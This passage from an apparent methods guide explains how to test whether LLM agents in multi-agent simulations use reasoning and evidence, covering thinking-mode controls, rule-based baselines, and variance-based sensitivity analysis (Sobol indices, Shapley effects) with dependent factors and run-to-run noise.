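Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their providers offer a setting to turn this thinking mode off, so the same model can serve as its own control. Comparing different models gives much weaker evidence of the effect of reasoning. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind. Agents read the titles and lyrics of 48 songs and recommended some of them, and some agents also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Seeing these counts moved recommendations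 away from the choices of independent agents, and the shift was 2.4 times as large for the eight non-reasoning models as for the five reasoning models. The ratio was 3.2 when the program also sorted the songs by popularity.

However, the reasoning models also scored higher on a general benchmark, and models with higher scores tended to herd less. Thinking, general ability or some other difference in training could explain the result. Herding also does not by itself show poor reasoning, since a reasoner might use a count of other agents' recommendations as information.

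Turning reasoning on and off in one model avoids those differences, but the switch is unreliable. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Flash's lowest setting still sends the request through the model's reasoning system, with very little computation. Settings with similar names also trigger different amounts of thinking at different providers, so the comparison is meaningful only within a model.

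Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, examined what models write when thinking is turned off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out at least one step of inference in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Such steps were less common for multiple-choice questions and rarest for yes-or-no questions. In the committee, turning thinking off would probably suppress reasoning better in the ballots than in the speeches. An experimenter should therefore read a sample of the "off" messages before using them as a control.

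Lei and colleagues make no claims about computation inside the model, and a model can use its notes without writing anything about them. Switching thinking on or off tests whether written-out thinking matters, which is a narrower question than whether the agents use content. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), turning thinking on changed the accuracy of simulated survey respondents by at most 2 percentage points, although each prediction took 3 to 21 times as long. The models may have used the information about the respondents just as well without writing out their thinking.

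Removing the content is a more direct way to test whether agents use it. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, used this kind of control in a study of why 94 people would or wouldn't buy three sunscreens. They shuffled the coded reasons among the people and products, which kept every reason as common as before but broke its link to the rating. For the committee, the program could give each agent notes of the same length and style about an unrelated question. If the votes have the same distribution as with the real notes, the content had no effect. An agent's stated reasons can't replace such a control, because when Pandey and Jajoo had language models produce reasons, these often sounded plausible but repeated the product description.

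### Rule-based agents in the same environment

A simple program can also replace the language model. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a game with 20 agents. Each agent manages polluting industry, green industry and military force, and may attack its neighbours in a network. Production and arms deplete a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out.

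The language-model agents ran on GPT-5 mini. In some conditions, they saw their neighbours' resources, announced their next attacks, or learned how truthful each neighbour had been. The rule-based agents in each run shared one fixed set of randomly drawn preferences for production and attack.

For each experiment with language models, Bhandary and colleagues picked the 1% of rule-based runs that most closely matched its resource levels over time and its attack rate. These runs reproduced the broad trends, so the trends alone are poor evidence of reasoning. But the match does not show that the language models followed a fixed rule. A flexible enough rule will fit many curves, and the experimenters selected these runs for their similarity from a large set with ten adjustable preferences.

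The effects of the conditions are more informative. Letting the language-model agents see their neighbours' resources nearly tripled their attacks and raised the surviving share of the biosphere from 3.5% to 22.6%. In a later set of runs, announcing attacks lowered the share of runs in which the biosphere collapsed from 40% to 7%. Bhandary and colleagues report that the matching rule-based runs did not capture such effects of the prompt. This suggests that the language-model agents responded to what they read, but the comparison is a weak test because the rule-based agents' fixed preferences included no rule for responding to announcements or reputations.

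A fairer rule-based baseline would have a rule for every input that the language model receives, such as "do not attack a neighbour that has announced an attack on you". The experimenter would fit the rules on some conditions and test them on the others. Rule-based runs take very little compute, so the experimenter can also estimate the full set of Sobol indices for them. If speaking order has the same index with rule-based agents as with language models, the effect probably comes from the schedule and protocol, not from anything specific to language models.

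### An agent working alone

A result that seems to come from interaction may appear without it. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested this in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, using a procedure called SocCogEval. They split eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B, into two groups with different private briefs about how to spend a budget, then had the copies talk in pairs within their groups for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy completed a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The outcome was average drift, where drift is the sum of the changes in a copy's five trait scores.

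In one control, the agents received their briefs but did nothing between the questionnaires. In another, each agent wrote privately about the budget for 30 rounds, with the same number of model calls and the same kind of memory as the agents that talked.

| Condition | Drift in a community grant scenario | Drift in a workplace automation scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Brief and private writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
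| Brief and conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation increased the drift by about 0.9 compared with the brief alone, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039). Compared with private writing, it increased the drift by only 0.23 and 0.20, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.14 and 0.39). About three quarters of the apparent effect of interaction therefore also occurred in agents that only wrote privately.

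The published averages for each run allow this to be expressed as shares of variance. If half of the runs have conversation and half have only the brief, conversation accounts for about 73% of the variance between runs in the first scenario and 63% in the second. If conversation is instead compared with private writing, the shares are 18% and 8%, and chance would produce about 8% with so few runs. The result therefore depends as much on a control's "off" setting as on its "on" setting. Each scenario had only eight runs with conversation and five with private writing, so the data are compatible with conversation having no effect beyond that of writing, and also with an additional effect of about 0.5.

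However, the behavior of an agent working alone does not reliably predict what a group will do if the agents normally respond to one another. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated the spread of posts among agents that saw how many of the accounts they followed had shared a post. Measurements of a single agent predicted how far posts spread in the full simulation only when the agent was tested with the same kind of social information.

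The same method would suit a committee whose members vote in turn and exchange no other messages. Before voting, an agent may have seen between zero and four earlier votes, which gives 31 possible sequences. Testing one copy of the agent on each sequence, once with a note for A and once with a note for B, takes 62 prompts, each repeated to average out chance. The answers would show whether the agent counts votes as an ideal reasoner does, copies the first vote, or follows some other rule.

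### The committee with agent type as a factor

Agent type can be a factor in the main experiment, so that the analyst can see how it changes the effects of the others. In the earlier committee with speaking order (O), persona leaning (P) and evidence (E), let R be +1 if the thinking mode is on and −1 if it is off. The invented formula gains one term:

Y = 0.5 + 0.10·O + 0.15·P + 0.05·E + 0.10·O·P + 0.05·E·R

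The two terms with E combine to 0.05·(1 + R)·E, which is 0.10·E with thinking on and zero with thinking off. The table gives the average probability of choosing A over all speaking orders and personas.

| | Notes favour A | Notes favour B |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Thinking off | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.50 in both rows, so the first-order index of agent type is zero. The new term adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance, raising it to 0.0475.

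| Factor | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Persona leaning | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Evidence | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Agent type | 0 | 0.05 |

In this committee, the evidence in the notes influences the vote only when thinking is on. Agent type still has the smallest total index, because the evidence moves the vote less than the persona and the speaking order do. An analyst who ranked the factors might therefore conclude that thinking hardly matters. To learn whether the evidence affects the vote through thinking, the analyst has to compare the interaction between thinking and evidence with the effect of evidence alone.

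Let a be the coefficient of E and b the coefficient of E·R. The effect of the notes is proportional to a + b with thinking on and to a − b with thinking off. If b is zero, the notes matter equally in both cases. With thinking off, the effect disappears if a and b are equal, as here, and reverses if b is larger than a. The squares of a and b determine the variance shares, so the shares are the same whether the effect disappears with thinking on or with thinking off, and the reader needs the table of averages to tell which happened.

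Computing the indices separately for each type of agent also helps. Evidence accounts for 19% of the variance with thinking on and none with thinking off.

A large first-order index for agent type would instead mean that switching the thinking mode changes the average vote, for example because the model is more likely to vote for A when thinking is on. This is a difference in priors, and it can occur even if neither version uses the notes.

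### Deciding in advance what each result would support

Once the runs are finished, an experimenter can easily read reasoning into almost any result. An order effect could be taken as a sign that agents learn from each other, and its absence as a sign that they judge independently. The experimenter should therefore write down, before the runs, what each pattern would support, including what counts as a large index and which effect sizes the experiment could miss. The following list would suit the committee.

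| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Evidence moves the vote in the right direction, and the effect disappears with thinking off | The agents need the thinking mode to use the notes |
| Evidence moves the vote equally with thinking on and off | The agents use the notes without needing the thinking mode, or the switch did not work |
| Real notes and unrelated notes lead to the same votes | The content of the notes has no effect under the conditions tested |
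| Labels or layout have a large total index, and evidence has almost none | The vote follows the presentation, at least for evidence of the strength tested |
| Agent type has a large first-order index but no interaction with evidence | The types of agent have different priors |
| Speaking order matters, but not when earlier speakers voted at random | The agents treat votes as information, as ideal reasoners would |
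| Speaking order matters even when earlier speakers voted at random | The agents copy others or respond to the position of messages |
| A rule fitted on some conditions predicts the votes in the others | The pattern of votes does not require a language model |
| Agents writing alone, with as many model calls, vote the same way | The votes do not depend on interaction between agents |
| The vote hardly varies | No conclusion about reasoning until the experimenter varies the inputs more widely |

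## When the factors are not independent

Sobol indices divide the variance into shares that add up to one only if the program draws the factors independently. Random assignment ensures this for most inputs to an LLM-agent simulation. But some combinations of prompts make no sense, some factors exist only in some runs, and a single edit to a persona can change two factors. Several statistical methods can handle dependent factors, though changing the experiment often works better.

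### Independence and factor interaction

Two factors are independent if knowing the value of one in a given run doesn't help predict the value of the other. This depends only on how the experimenter draws the inputs, so they can check it in the list of planned runs before making any model calls. If the program chooses the persona with one coin toss and the notes with another, the two factors are independent.

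The factors remain independent even if the persona strongly affects how agents read the notes. For example, agents whose persona leans toward A might dismiss any notes that favour B. This is an interaction between factors, which the standard method handles.

Factors can also be dependent without interacting. An experimenter might write each persona and its notes together as a short character sketch, so that most agents that lean toward A also have notes that favour A. The draws of persona and notes are then dependent, though each factor may still shift the vote by a fixed amount whatever the value of the other.

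Dropping failed runs can also make factors dependent. Suppose an experimenter combines long or short notes with a large or small model, and all four combinations are equally likely. If long notes always crash the small model and the experimenter drops those runs, long notes and the large model have a correlation of 0.5 in the remaining runs.

### What correlation does to the indices

Let X₁ be the leaning of the personas and X₂ the direction of the notes, each +1 for A or −1 for B with equal probability. The outcome is a score for option A, Y = X₁ + X₂. Each factor has a variance of 1, and Y has no interaction term. If the personas and notes point the same way in 80% of runs, their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

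- **Total variance:** 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2.
- **First-order index:** For a given X₁, the average of X₂ is 0.6·X₁, so the average of Y is 1.6·X₁. The variance of this average is 1.6² = 2.56, and the index is 2.56 / 3.2 = 0.8.
- **Total index:** For a given X₂, the variance of X₁ is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and the index is 0.64 / 3.2 = 0.2.

Both factors have the same indices because the formula is symmetric in them. The first-order indices sum to 1.6, since each includes variance that the two factors share, and the total indices sum to only 0.4. With independent factors, a factor's first-order index cannot exceed its total index, so this pattern is a sign of dependence.

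Dependence doesn't always leave such a sign. If personas and notes point in opposite directions in 80% of runs, the correlation is −0.6 and the figures are reversed, with first-order indices of 0.2 and total indices of 0.8. An analyst who assumed independence would take these figures as evidence of a strong interaction, although the formula has none. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) derives the general formulas for normally distributed factors, which give the same values here.

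Shapley effects add up to one even when the factors are dependent. They apply a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a team earns among its members. Owen used it in 2014 to divide variance among independent factors, and Song, Nelson and Staum recommended it in 2016 for dependent ones. The analyst adds the factors one at a time and records how much each addition raises the explained share of the variance, Var(E[Y | factors added so far]) / Var(Y). A factor's Shapley effect is the average increase from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

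In the example, adding the personas raises the explained share by 0.8 if they come before the notes and by 0.2 if they come after. Their Shapley effect is the average of the two, 0.5, and the notes have the same Shapley effect. With more than two factors, the Shapley effect need not be the average of the first-order and total indices. Iooss and Prieur give an example with three factors in which it can be larger than both indices.

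### Combinations that make no sense

Suppose the committee is choosing between a clinic and a library. One factor is whether an agent's persona is a long-time resident or someone who moved to town yesterday. Another is whether the persona argued for the clinic at last year's meeting. A newcomer can't have done so, so only three of the four combinations are possible. Suppose these three are equally likely and produce the following invented results.

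| Persona | Argued for the clinic last year | Probability that the group chooses the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | No | 0.50 |
| Resident | No | 0.50 |
| Resident | Yes | 0.80 |

Having argued for the clinic raises the probability by 0.30 among residents. Measuring the interaction would require comparing this with the effect among newcomers, which doesn't exist. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) analyse a case with the same structure in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. A description without an interaction term can always fit three such results exactly, and they prefer it because it is the simplest. But the data can't show that it is the right one, and they note that every decomposition of this kind has the same problem when combinations are missing.

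A common way to estimate Sobol indices, which keeps some factors fixed and redraws the others, also fails here because for a newcomer there is nothing to redraw. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) illustrates such impossible combinations with sea turtles, which can be male or bearing eggs but not both. Shapley effects are still defined. For the three personas, they are 0.875 for having argued and 0.125 for residence, although residence made no difference between the two personas that had not argued.

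It is better to replace the two factors with one that has three settings: newcomer, resident who stayed silent, and resident who argued. The program can draw this factor independently of the schedule and the notes, so the standard indices apply. The analyst loses the separate shares for residence and arguing but can still report the average output for each setting. These three averages contain all the information the runs provide about residence and arguing.

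### Factors that exist only in some runs

Speaking order has no meaning when all agents act simultaneously. Suppose it shifts the probability of choosing A by 0.2 in either direction in sequential runs, which make up half of all runs, and has no effect in the others. Let O be the order (+1 or −1 with equal odds) and T the timing (1 for sequential, 0 for simultaneous):

Y = 0.5 + 0.2·O·T

The program draws an order in every run but ignores it in simultaneous runs, so O and T are independent. Y varies around 0.5 with a variance of 0.2² = 0.04 in sequential runs and is always 0.5 in simultaneous runs, so its overall variance is 0.02.

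- **Order:** Averaged over both kinds of timing, the order shifts Y by 0.1 in either direction. This is a variance of 0.01, so the first-order index is 0.5. With the timing fixed, only the order can change Y, so the total index is 1.
- **Timing:** Y averages 0.5 under both kinds of timing, so the first-order index is 0. With the order fixed, changing the timing moves Y between 0.5 and either 0.7 or 0.3. This is a variance of 0.01, so the total index is 0.5.

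If the share of sequential runs is p, the first-order index of order is p and the total index of timing is 1 − p.

| Share of sequential runs | Order, first-order | Order, total | Timing, first-order | Timing, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The agents behave in the same way in all three rows, so a report of these indices should state the share of sequential runs.

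Bartók, Pelamatti and Chabridon (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis in the presence of hierarchical variables, a first attempt*, derive Sobol indices for factors that exist only in some runs. One of their examples is the cost of heating a home, where the floor number exists only for apartments. Their formulas give the same values for speaking order. They assume that such a factor is independent of the one that activates it, which they describe as particularly limiting. This assumption is easy to satisfy for speaking order because the program can draw an order even when it doesn't use it.

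The unused values affect the computed indices. The next table shows three ways of recording the order for the same simultaneous runs. Half of all runs are sequential.

| Order recorded for simultaneous runs | Order, first-order | Order, total | Timing, first-order | Timing, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random order | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always +1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "None", as a third setting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

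When "none" is one of the settings, the recorded order also reveals the timing, so timing appears to have no effect of its own. A default of +1 has the same effect, but weaker. Only the random order keeps the factors independent.

Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*, which simulates wheat farming with 14 parameters. The simulated farmer can fertilize up to three times, so the third dose exists in only some of the 5,000 simulated plans. Pianet and colleagues argue that giving unused parameters default values distorts Sobol indices, and that Sobol analysis is not well defined for such a design. They instead use another measure of statistical dependence, which treats unused parameters as absent.

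They report two versions of this measure. Across all plans, the third dose accounted for 8.7% of the dependence between the inputs and the wheat yield, less than the first dose (19.0%) or the second (20.6%). The other version corrects for how often each dose was used, dividing by the square of the proportion of plans that included it. The third dose, used in a quarter of the plans, then ranked first at 28.0%, ahead of the second (16.1%) and the first (6.6%). The uncorrected ranking suits someone studying what drives yields across all the plans, and the corrected one suits a farmer who has already decided to fertilize three times.

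Their objection to Sobol indices applies to inputs that the simulator can't draw freely. The indices are well defined for speaking order, but they measure its effect only across all runs. To measure how much order matters in the sequential runs, where it exists, the analyst can analyse those runs separately. Order accounts for all of the variance within them, whatever their share of the total.

### One edit that changes two factors

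A persona can give an agent information as well as an identity. Suppose half of the runs use the persona "You are a nurse at the county hospital, which turned away 40 patients last month", and the other half use "You are a librarian". Agents can learn about the patients only from the nurse persona. If the nurses vote for the clinic, we can't tell whether they do so because they are nurses or because they know that the hospital turned patients away.

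Statistical methods still produce numbers for the two factors, but the numbers depend on the method. Occupation and fact always change together, so they have the same first-order index. Both total indices are zero, because fixing one factor also fixes the other. Their Shapley effects are also equal, even if only the fact influences the agents. Owen and Prieur prove this for any two factors that determine each other.

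The decomposition by Ferrere and colleagues instead assigns the whole effect to whichever factor comes first in the list. In one of their tests, the outcome is the sign of X₁ − X₂ + 0.5·X₃, where X₃ always equals X₂. The method attributes nothing to X₃, even though X₃ appears in the formula, because X₂ already contains the same information.

Only new runs can separate the effect of occupation from the effect of the fact. The experimenter can move the fact to the notes and draw it independently of occupation, so that some nurses don't receive it and some librarians do. The separation may still be incomplete, because a model can associate nurses with crowded hospitals even if no prompt mentions them. The report should then describe the factor as occupation plus everything the model associates with it.

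### Beliefs after the first step

An agent's starting stance can be a factor if the prompt assigns it, but its opinion after the first round can't, because that opinion results from the schedule, the notes and the messages. The same is true of the length of the discussion and the number of messages an agent has sent. An analyst who enters such a result as a factor attributes variance to it that should be attributed to its causes.

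Suppose half of the runs open with an agent that favours A and half with one that favours B. After the first round, the majority agrees with the opening speaker in 90% of runs, and the final vote always follows this majority. The correlation between the opening speaker's preference and the vote is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so this preference accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the vote. The other 36% is run-to-run noise.

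Now the analyst adds the first-round majority as a second factor.

| | Opening speaker | First-round majority |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.64 | 1 |
| Total index | 0 | 0.36 |
| Shapley effect | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The total index of the opening speaker falls to zero because knowing the speaker adds no information about the vote once we know the majority. An analyst who discards factors with a total index of zero would drop the only factor the experimenter controlled. The Shapley effect also halves the speaker's share.

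It is better to analyse the first-round majority as a separate outcome. The opening speaker accounts for 64% of its variance too, which suggests that speaking order has its effect in the first round. To test whether the majority causes the final vote, the experimenter can assign it by starting each run at the second round with a prepared first-round transcript. The program would draw the transcript at random from a set, independently of the notes and of who speaks next. The transcript is then an input, but the analysis describes a simulation that begins one round later.

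### Comparing the methods for dependent factors

If a correlation comes only from how the experimenter wrote the prompts, the simplest solution is to draw the factors independently and run the simulation again. But some correlations belong to the population that the simulation is meant to represent. Personas based on survey records, for example, may combine occupations and opinions in the proportions found in a real town. Drawing the two independently would produce many personas with combinations that are rare in that town.

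Grouping correlated factors avoids the problem without changing the population. If occupation and opinion are correlated with each other but independent of the schedule, the standard method gives one index for the pair and another for the schedule. Iooss and Prieur consider grouping unsatisfactory because an analyst may need a separate index for each factor in a group. But the group's index is enough for many claims about LLM-agent simulations, such as the claim that a committee's composition matters more than its speaking order.

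For analysts who do need separate values, the table compares the methods on the earlier example, in which persona and notes have a correlation of 0.6. It shows the share each method assigns to the notes when both factors have equal effects and when the agents ignore the notes (Y = X₁).

| Method | Notes, if both factors matter equally | Notes, if the agents ignore them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
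| New runs with independent draws | 0.5 | 0 | May overrepresent rare kinds of people |
| One index for the group | No separate value | No separate value | Does not divide the group |
| First-order and total indices | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.36 and 0 | Do not add up to one |
| Generalized Hoeffding decomposition | 0.5 | 0 | Shares can be negative |
| Shapley effects | 0.5 | 0.18 | A factor with no effect can get a share |
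| Proportional marginal effects | 0.5 | 0 | A cause that acts through another listed factor can get no share |

**First-order and total indices.** Kucherenko and colleagues developed a way to estimate first-order and total indices for dependent inputs. It requires sampling some factors conditional on the others, which is easy for lists of prompts because the experimenter sets the probabilities. Mara and Tarantola add two more indices per factor, so the first-order and total indices each have one version that includes the factor's dependence on the others and one that excludes it. In the example with equal effects, the values are 0.8 with the dependence and 0.2 without it. Mara and Tarantola designed their sampling procedures for continuous inputs, so the procedures do not apply directly to a choice among persona texts.

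The first-order and total indices are more informative together than either is alone. If the agents ignore the notes, the notes have a first-order index of 0.36 and a total index of 0, which together show that the notes predict the vote only through their correlation with the persona.

**Generalized Hoeffding decompositions** divide the outcome into separate terms, as the standard decomposition does, but allow the factors to be dependent. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur developed one in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011). Each factor's share of the outcome's variance is the sum of two parts, one from the variance of its own term and one from that term's covariance with the others. In the example with equal effects, these are 1 / 3.2 = 0.31 and 0.6 / 3.2 = 0.19, which add up to 0.5.

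The covariance part can make a share negative, as *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) acknowledges. Suppose the persona has three times the effect of the notes, so that Y = 3X₁ + X₂, and the two push Y in opposite directions in 80% of runs. The notes' share is then (1 − 1.8) / 6.4, or −12.5%. Owen and Prieur object that a factor with no effect would rank above the notes, because its share would be zero. The Shapley effect of the notes is 10%.

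Early versions of the decomposition also needed strict conditions on the inputs. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) relaxes them, proving that a unique decomposition exists if no factor is a function of the others and the remaining dependence is not too extreme. Ferrere and colleagues give an exact formula for lists of prompts, and the result is unique if every combination of settings can occur.

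Shapley effects are never negative, always add up to one, and exist even when some combinations of factor values are missing. Their main drawback is that a factor with no effect can get a positive share because it is correlated with one that matters. Iooss and Prieur show this for Y = X₁, where the share of X₂ is half the squared correlation between X₁ and X₂. With a correlation of 0.6, notes that the agents ignore get 18% of the variance, which a researcher could easily mistake for proof that the agents use evidence. A Shapley effect near zero is more informative because it shows that the factor contributes little, either directly or through its correlations.

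Shapley effects also combine a factor's own effect with its part in interactions, even when the factors are independent. In the original committee, with first-order indices of 0.22 for order, 0.50 for persona and 0.06 for evidence, the Shapley effects are 0.33, 0.61 and 0.06. The interaction between order and persona is split equally between their Shapley effects, so it can't be seen separately. An analyst with independent factors should therefore report Sobol indices.

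**Proportional marginal effects.** Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, propose these to fix the problem of factors with no effect, which the literature calls "Shapley's joke". They divide the variance in proportion to what each factor adds when the others are already known. For two factors, the formula is simply

PMEᵢ = STᵢ / (ST₁ + ST₂)

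If the agents ignore the notes, the total index of the notes is zero, and so is their share. Herin and colleagues prove that factors the outcome does not depend on always get a share of zero, provided that no factor is a function of the others. Proportional marginal effects also separate strong factors from weak ones more sharply than Shapley effects do. If the persona has twice the effect of the notes and the correlation is 0.6, the Shapley effects are 0.63 and 0.37, while the proportional marginal effects are 0.80 and 0.20. In this simple case, independent draws would also give 0.80 and 0.20.

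Proportional marginal effects are less suitable when one listed factor is a result of another. In the example of the opening speaker, the first-round majority would get all of the variance and the speaker none, although the speaker caused most of it. A share of zero means that the outcome can be predicted without the factor, not that the factor has no causal effect. Herin and colleagues recommend reading proportional marginal effects alongside Shapley effects, and *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) does so for estimates of the radiation dose from CT scans. If a factor has a positive Shapley effect but a proportional marginal effect of zero, the analyst should check whether it is merely correlated with a cause or acts through another listed factor.

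These methods assume that the factors fully determine the outcome, so an analyst should apply them to estimated probabilities or averages over repeated runs. Otherwise, run-to-run noise can give a factor with no effect a positive total index, and therefore a positive proportional marginal effect.

### Deciding what to do with a persona prompt

Suppose an experimenter wants to compare two personas for the committee. One is "You are a nurse at the county hospital, which turned away 40 patients last month. You have wanted a clinic for years. The first speaker has already convinced you." The other describes a librarian who has wanted a new library for years. If the program swaps one whole text for the other, the index for "persona" combines the effects of at least four differences. The following steps separate them where possible.

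1. **List everything that changes between the texts.** Here, this includes the occupation, a fact, a stated leaning and a claim about the discussion.
2. **Remove anything that the run itself should determine.** Whether the first speaker convinces an agent is a result of the discussion. The claim is also impossible for the agent that speaks first.
3. **Try to change each remaining part by itself.** The experimenter writes out all the combinations and reads them. If they make sense, the parts become separate factors, and the program draws each one independently.
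4. **Merge parts that allow only some combinations.** The result is a single factor whose settings are the combinations that make sense. If a part has no meaning in some runs, the program can still draw a value for it and ignore the value in those runs.
5. **Group parts that no rewriting can separate.** The report gives one index for the group and names everything it contains.
6. **Keep a correlation only if the research question requires it.** If the committee should resemble a real town, the analyst can report an index for the correlated group, then use Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects to examine its parts.

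For the nurse and the librarian, the result is as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Decision | What the experiment uses |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a nurse at the county hospital" | Group | Occupation, with everything the model associates with it |
| "which turned away 40 patients last month" | Separate | A sentence in the notes, present or absent for either occupation |
| "You have wanted a clinic for years" | Separate | A stated leaning toward the clinic or the library |
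| "The first speaker has already convinced you" | Abandon | No factor; the agent's opinion after the first round is an additional outcome |

All eight combinations of the three remaining factors make sense, including a nurse who has wanted a library for years. Before the main runs, the experimenter can give a separate copy of the agent the nurse persona, without saying that the hospital has been turning patients away, and ask whether it has. If the agent usually answers yes, the occupation still conveys part of the information, so a small sensitivity index for the sentence in the notes would not show that the agents ignored the hospital's problems.

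## Choosing the design and the number of runs

After choosing the factors, the experimenter must decide which combinations of settings to run and how many times to repeat each one. Statisticians developed the standard designs for Sobol indices mainly for simulators that always give the same output for the same inputs. In LLM-agent simulations, run-to-run noise can make a factor with no effect look important, and it largely determines which design gives the most information for a given budget.

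### The Saltelli scheme

The most common design, which Andrea Saltelli proposed in 2002, compares runs that differ in only one factor or share the value of only one. With k factors and a sample size of N, it works as follows.

1. The program draws a table with N rows and 2k columns, in which every entry is an independent draw for one factor. The left half of the table is matrix A and the right half is matrix B. Each row of A or B is a complete set of inputs for one run.
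2. For each factor i, the program copies A and replaces column i with column i of B. This produces k more matrices, called Aᵢ here.
3. It runs the simulation once for every row of every matrix, which takes N(k + 2) runs.
4. It estimates the variance V of the outcome from the runs in A and B.
5. It compares the outcomes row by row and averages over the N rows:

Sᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σ f(B)·[f(Aᵢ) − f(A)] / V

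STᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(Aᵢ)]² / V

Here f(A) is the outcome of a row in matrix A, and likewise for the other matrices. The second formula is Jansen's estimator. The next table follows one row for the three-factor committee, using the true probability of choosing option A as the outcome.

| Row taken from | Order, persona, evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, −1 | 0.80 |
| B | −1, −1, +1 | 0.40 |
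| A, with order from B | −1, +1, −1 | 0.40 |
| A, with persona from B | +1, −1, −1 | 0.30 |
| A, with evidence from B | +1, +1, +1 | 0.90 |

The first and fourth rows differ only in the persona, so the persona must have caused the drop from 0.80 to 0.30. This row of the design adds ½ × 0.50² = 0.125 to the sum for the persona's total index. The second and fourth rows share only the persona, so if their outcomes tend to be high or low together over many rows of the design, the persona matters by itself. This row adds 0.40 × (0.30 − 0.80) = −0.20 to the first-order sum. A single row's contribution can easily be negative, but over many rows the averages approach 0.0325 for the total index and 0.0225 for the first-order index. Dividing them by the variance of 0.045 gives the familiar 0.72 and 0.50.

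Many other formulas exist. The R package *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021) offers four for the first-order index and eight for the total index. Puy, Becker and colleagues (*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, 2020) tested eight total-index formulas on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's was among the most accurate, both for ranking inputs and for estimating the indices. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (*Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, 2020) found that two base matrices work better than three or more. These comparisons are a good reason to choose Jansen's formula for a deterministic simulator, but they do not cover run-to-run noise.

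The scheme needs many runs. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) uses 4,096 rows for nine factors, which takes 45,056 runs. At 200 language-model calls per run, that would be about nine million calls. Swapping a whole group of columns at once reduces the number of runs. Twelve factors in three groups take 5N runs instead of 14N, but the analysis then gives indices only for the groups.

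### What noise does to the indices

The committee's figure of 0.045 is the variance of its probability of choosing A. A single run gives only a yes or a no, and since the committee chooses A in half of all runs, this outcome has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The factors account for 0.045 of that, and the other 0.205 is noise. The persona contributes 0.0225 in both cases, so its first-order index is 0.50 for the probability but 0.09 for the outcome of a single run.

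The total index changes in a more misleading way. Suppose the experimenter adds an inert factor, such as the file format of the saved transcript. Jansen's formula compares a run in A with a run that differs only in file format. The two runs have separate noise, so their votes often differ even though the format has no effect. Half the average squared difference is then the noise variance, 0.205, and the estimated total index is 0.205 / 0.25 = 0.82.

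| Factor | First-order, probability | First-order, single runs | Total, probability | Total, single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Persona leaning | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Evidence | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| File format (inert) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

In the columns for single runs, noise causes nearly all of the gap between the tiny first-order indices and the huge total indices. An analyst who saw only those columns could mistake it for strong interactions between factors, which are the normal cause of such a gap. More runs do not remove the noise from the total index, because the estimate for the file format converges on 0.82. Another formula does not remove it either, because a total index measures everything that the other factors leave unexplained, including noise. Noise does not bias the first-order index upward, because its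 formula multiplies outcomes from separate runs, whose noise is unrelated and averages out. Noise only enlarges the variance in the denominator, which lowers the index.

Reusing stored results can also affect the estimate. When a factor has two equally likely settings, half of the column swaps leave the row unchanged. If the program reuses the earlier vote for these rows instead of running the committee again, half of the differences are exactly zero. The inert factor's index then falls to 0.41, though neither this value nor the earlier one measures any effect of the file format.

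The same problem arises outside Sobol analysis. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typing errors, and found that such changes could account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. They ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of the changes from noise, and they describe this share as an upper bound.

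### Removing the noise or reporting it

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to run each row several times and analyse the average. With r of these repeated runs, called replicates, the noise variance falls to 0.205 / r.

| Replicates per row | Persona, first-order | File format, total |
|---|---|---|
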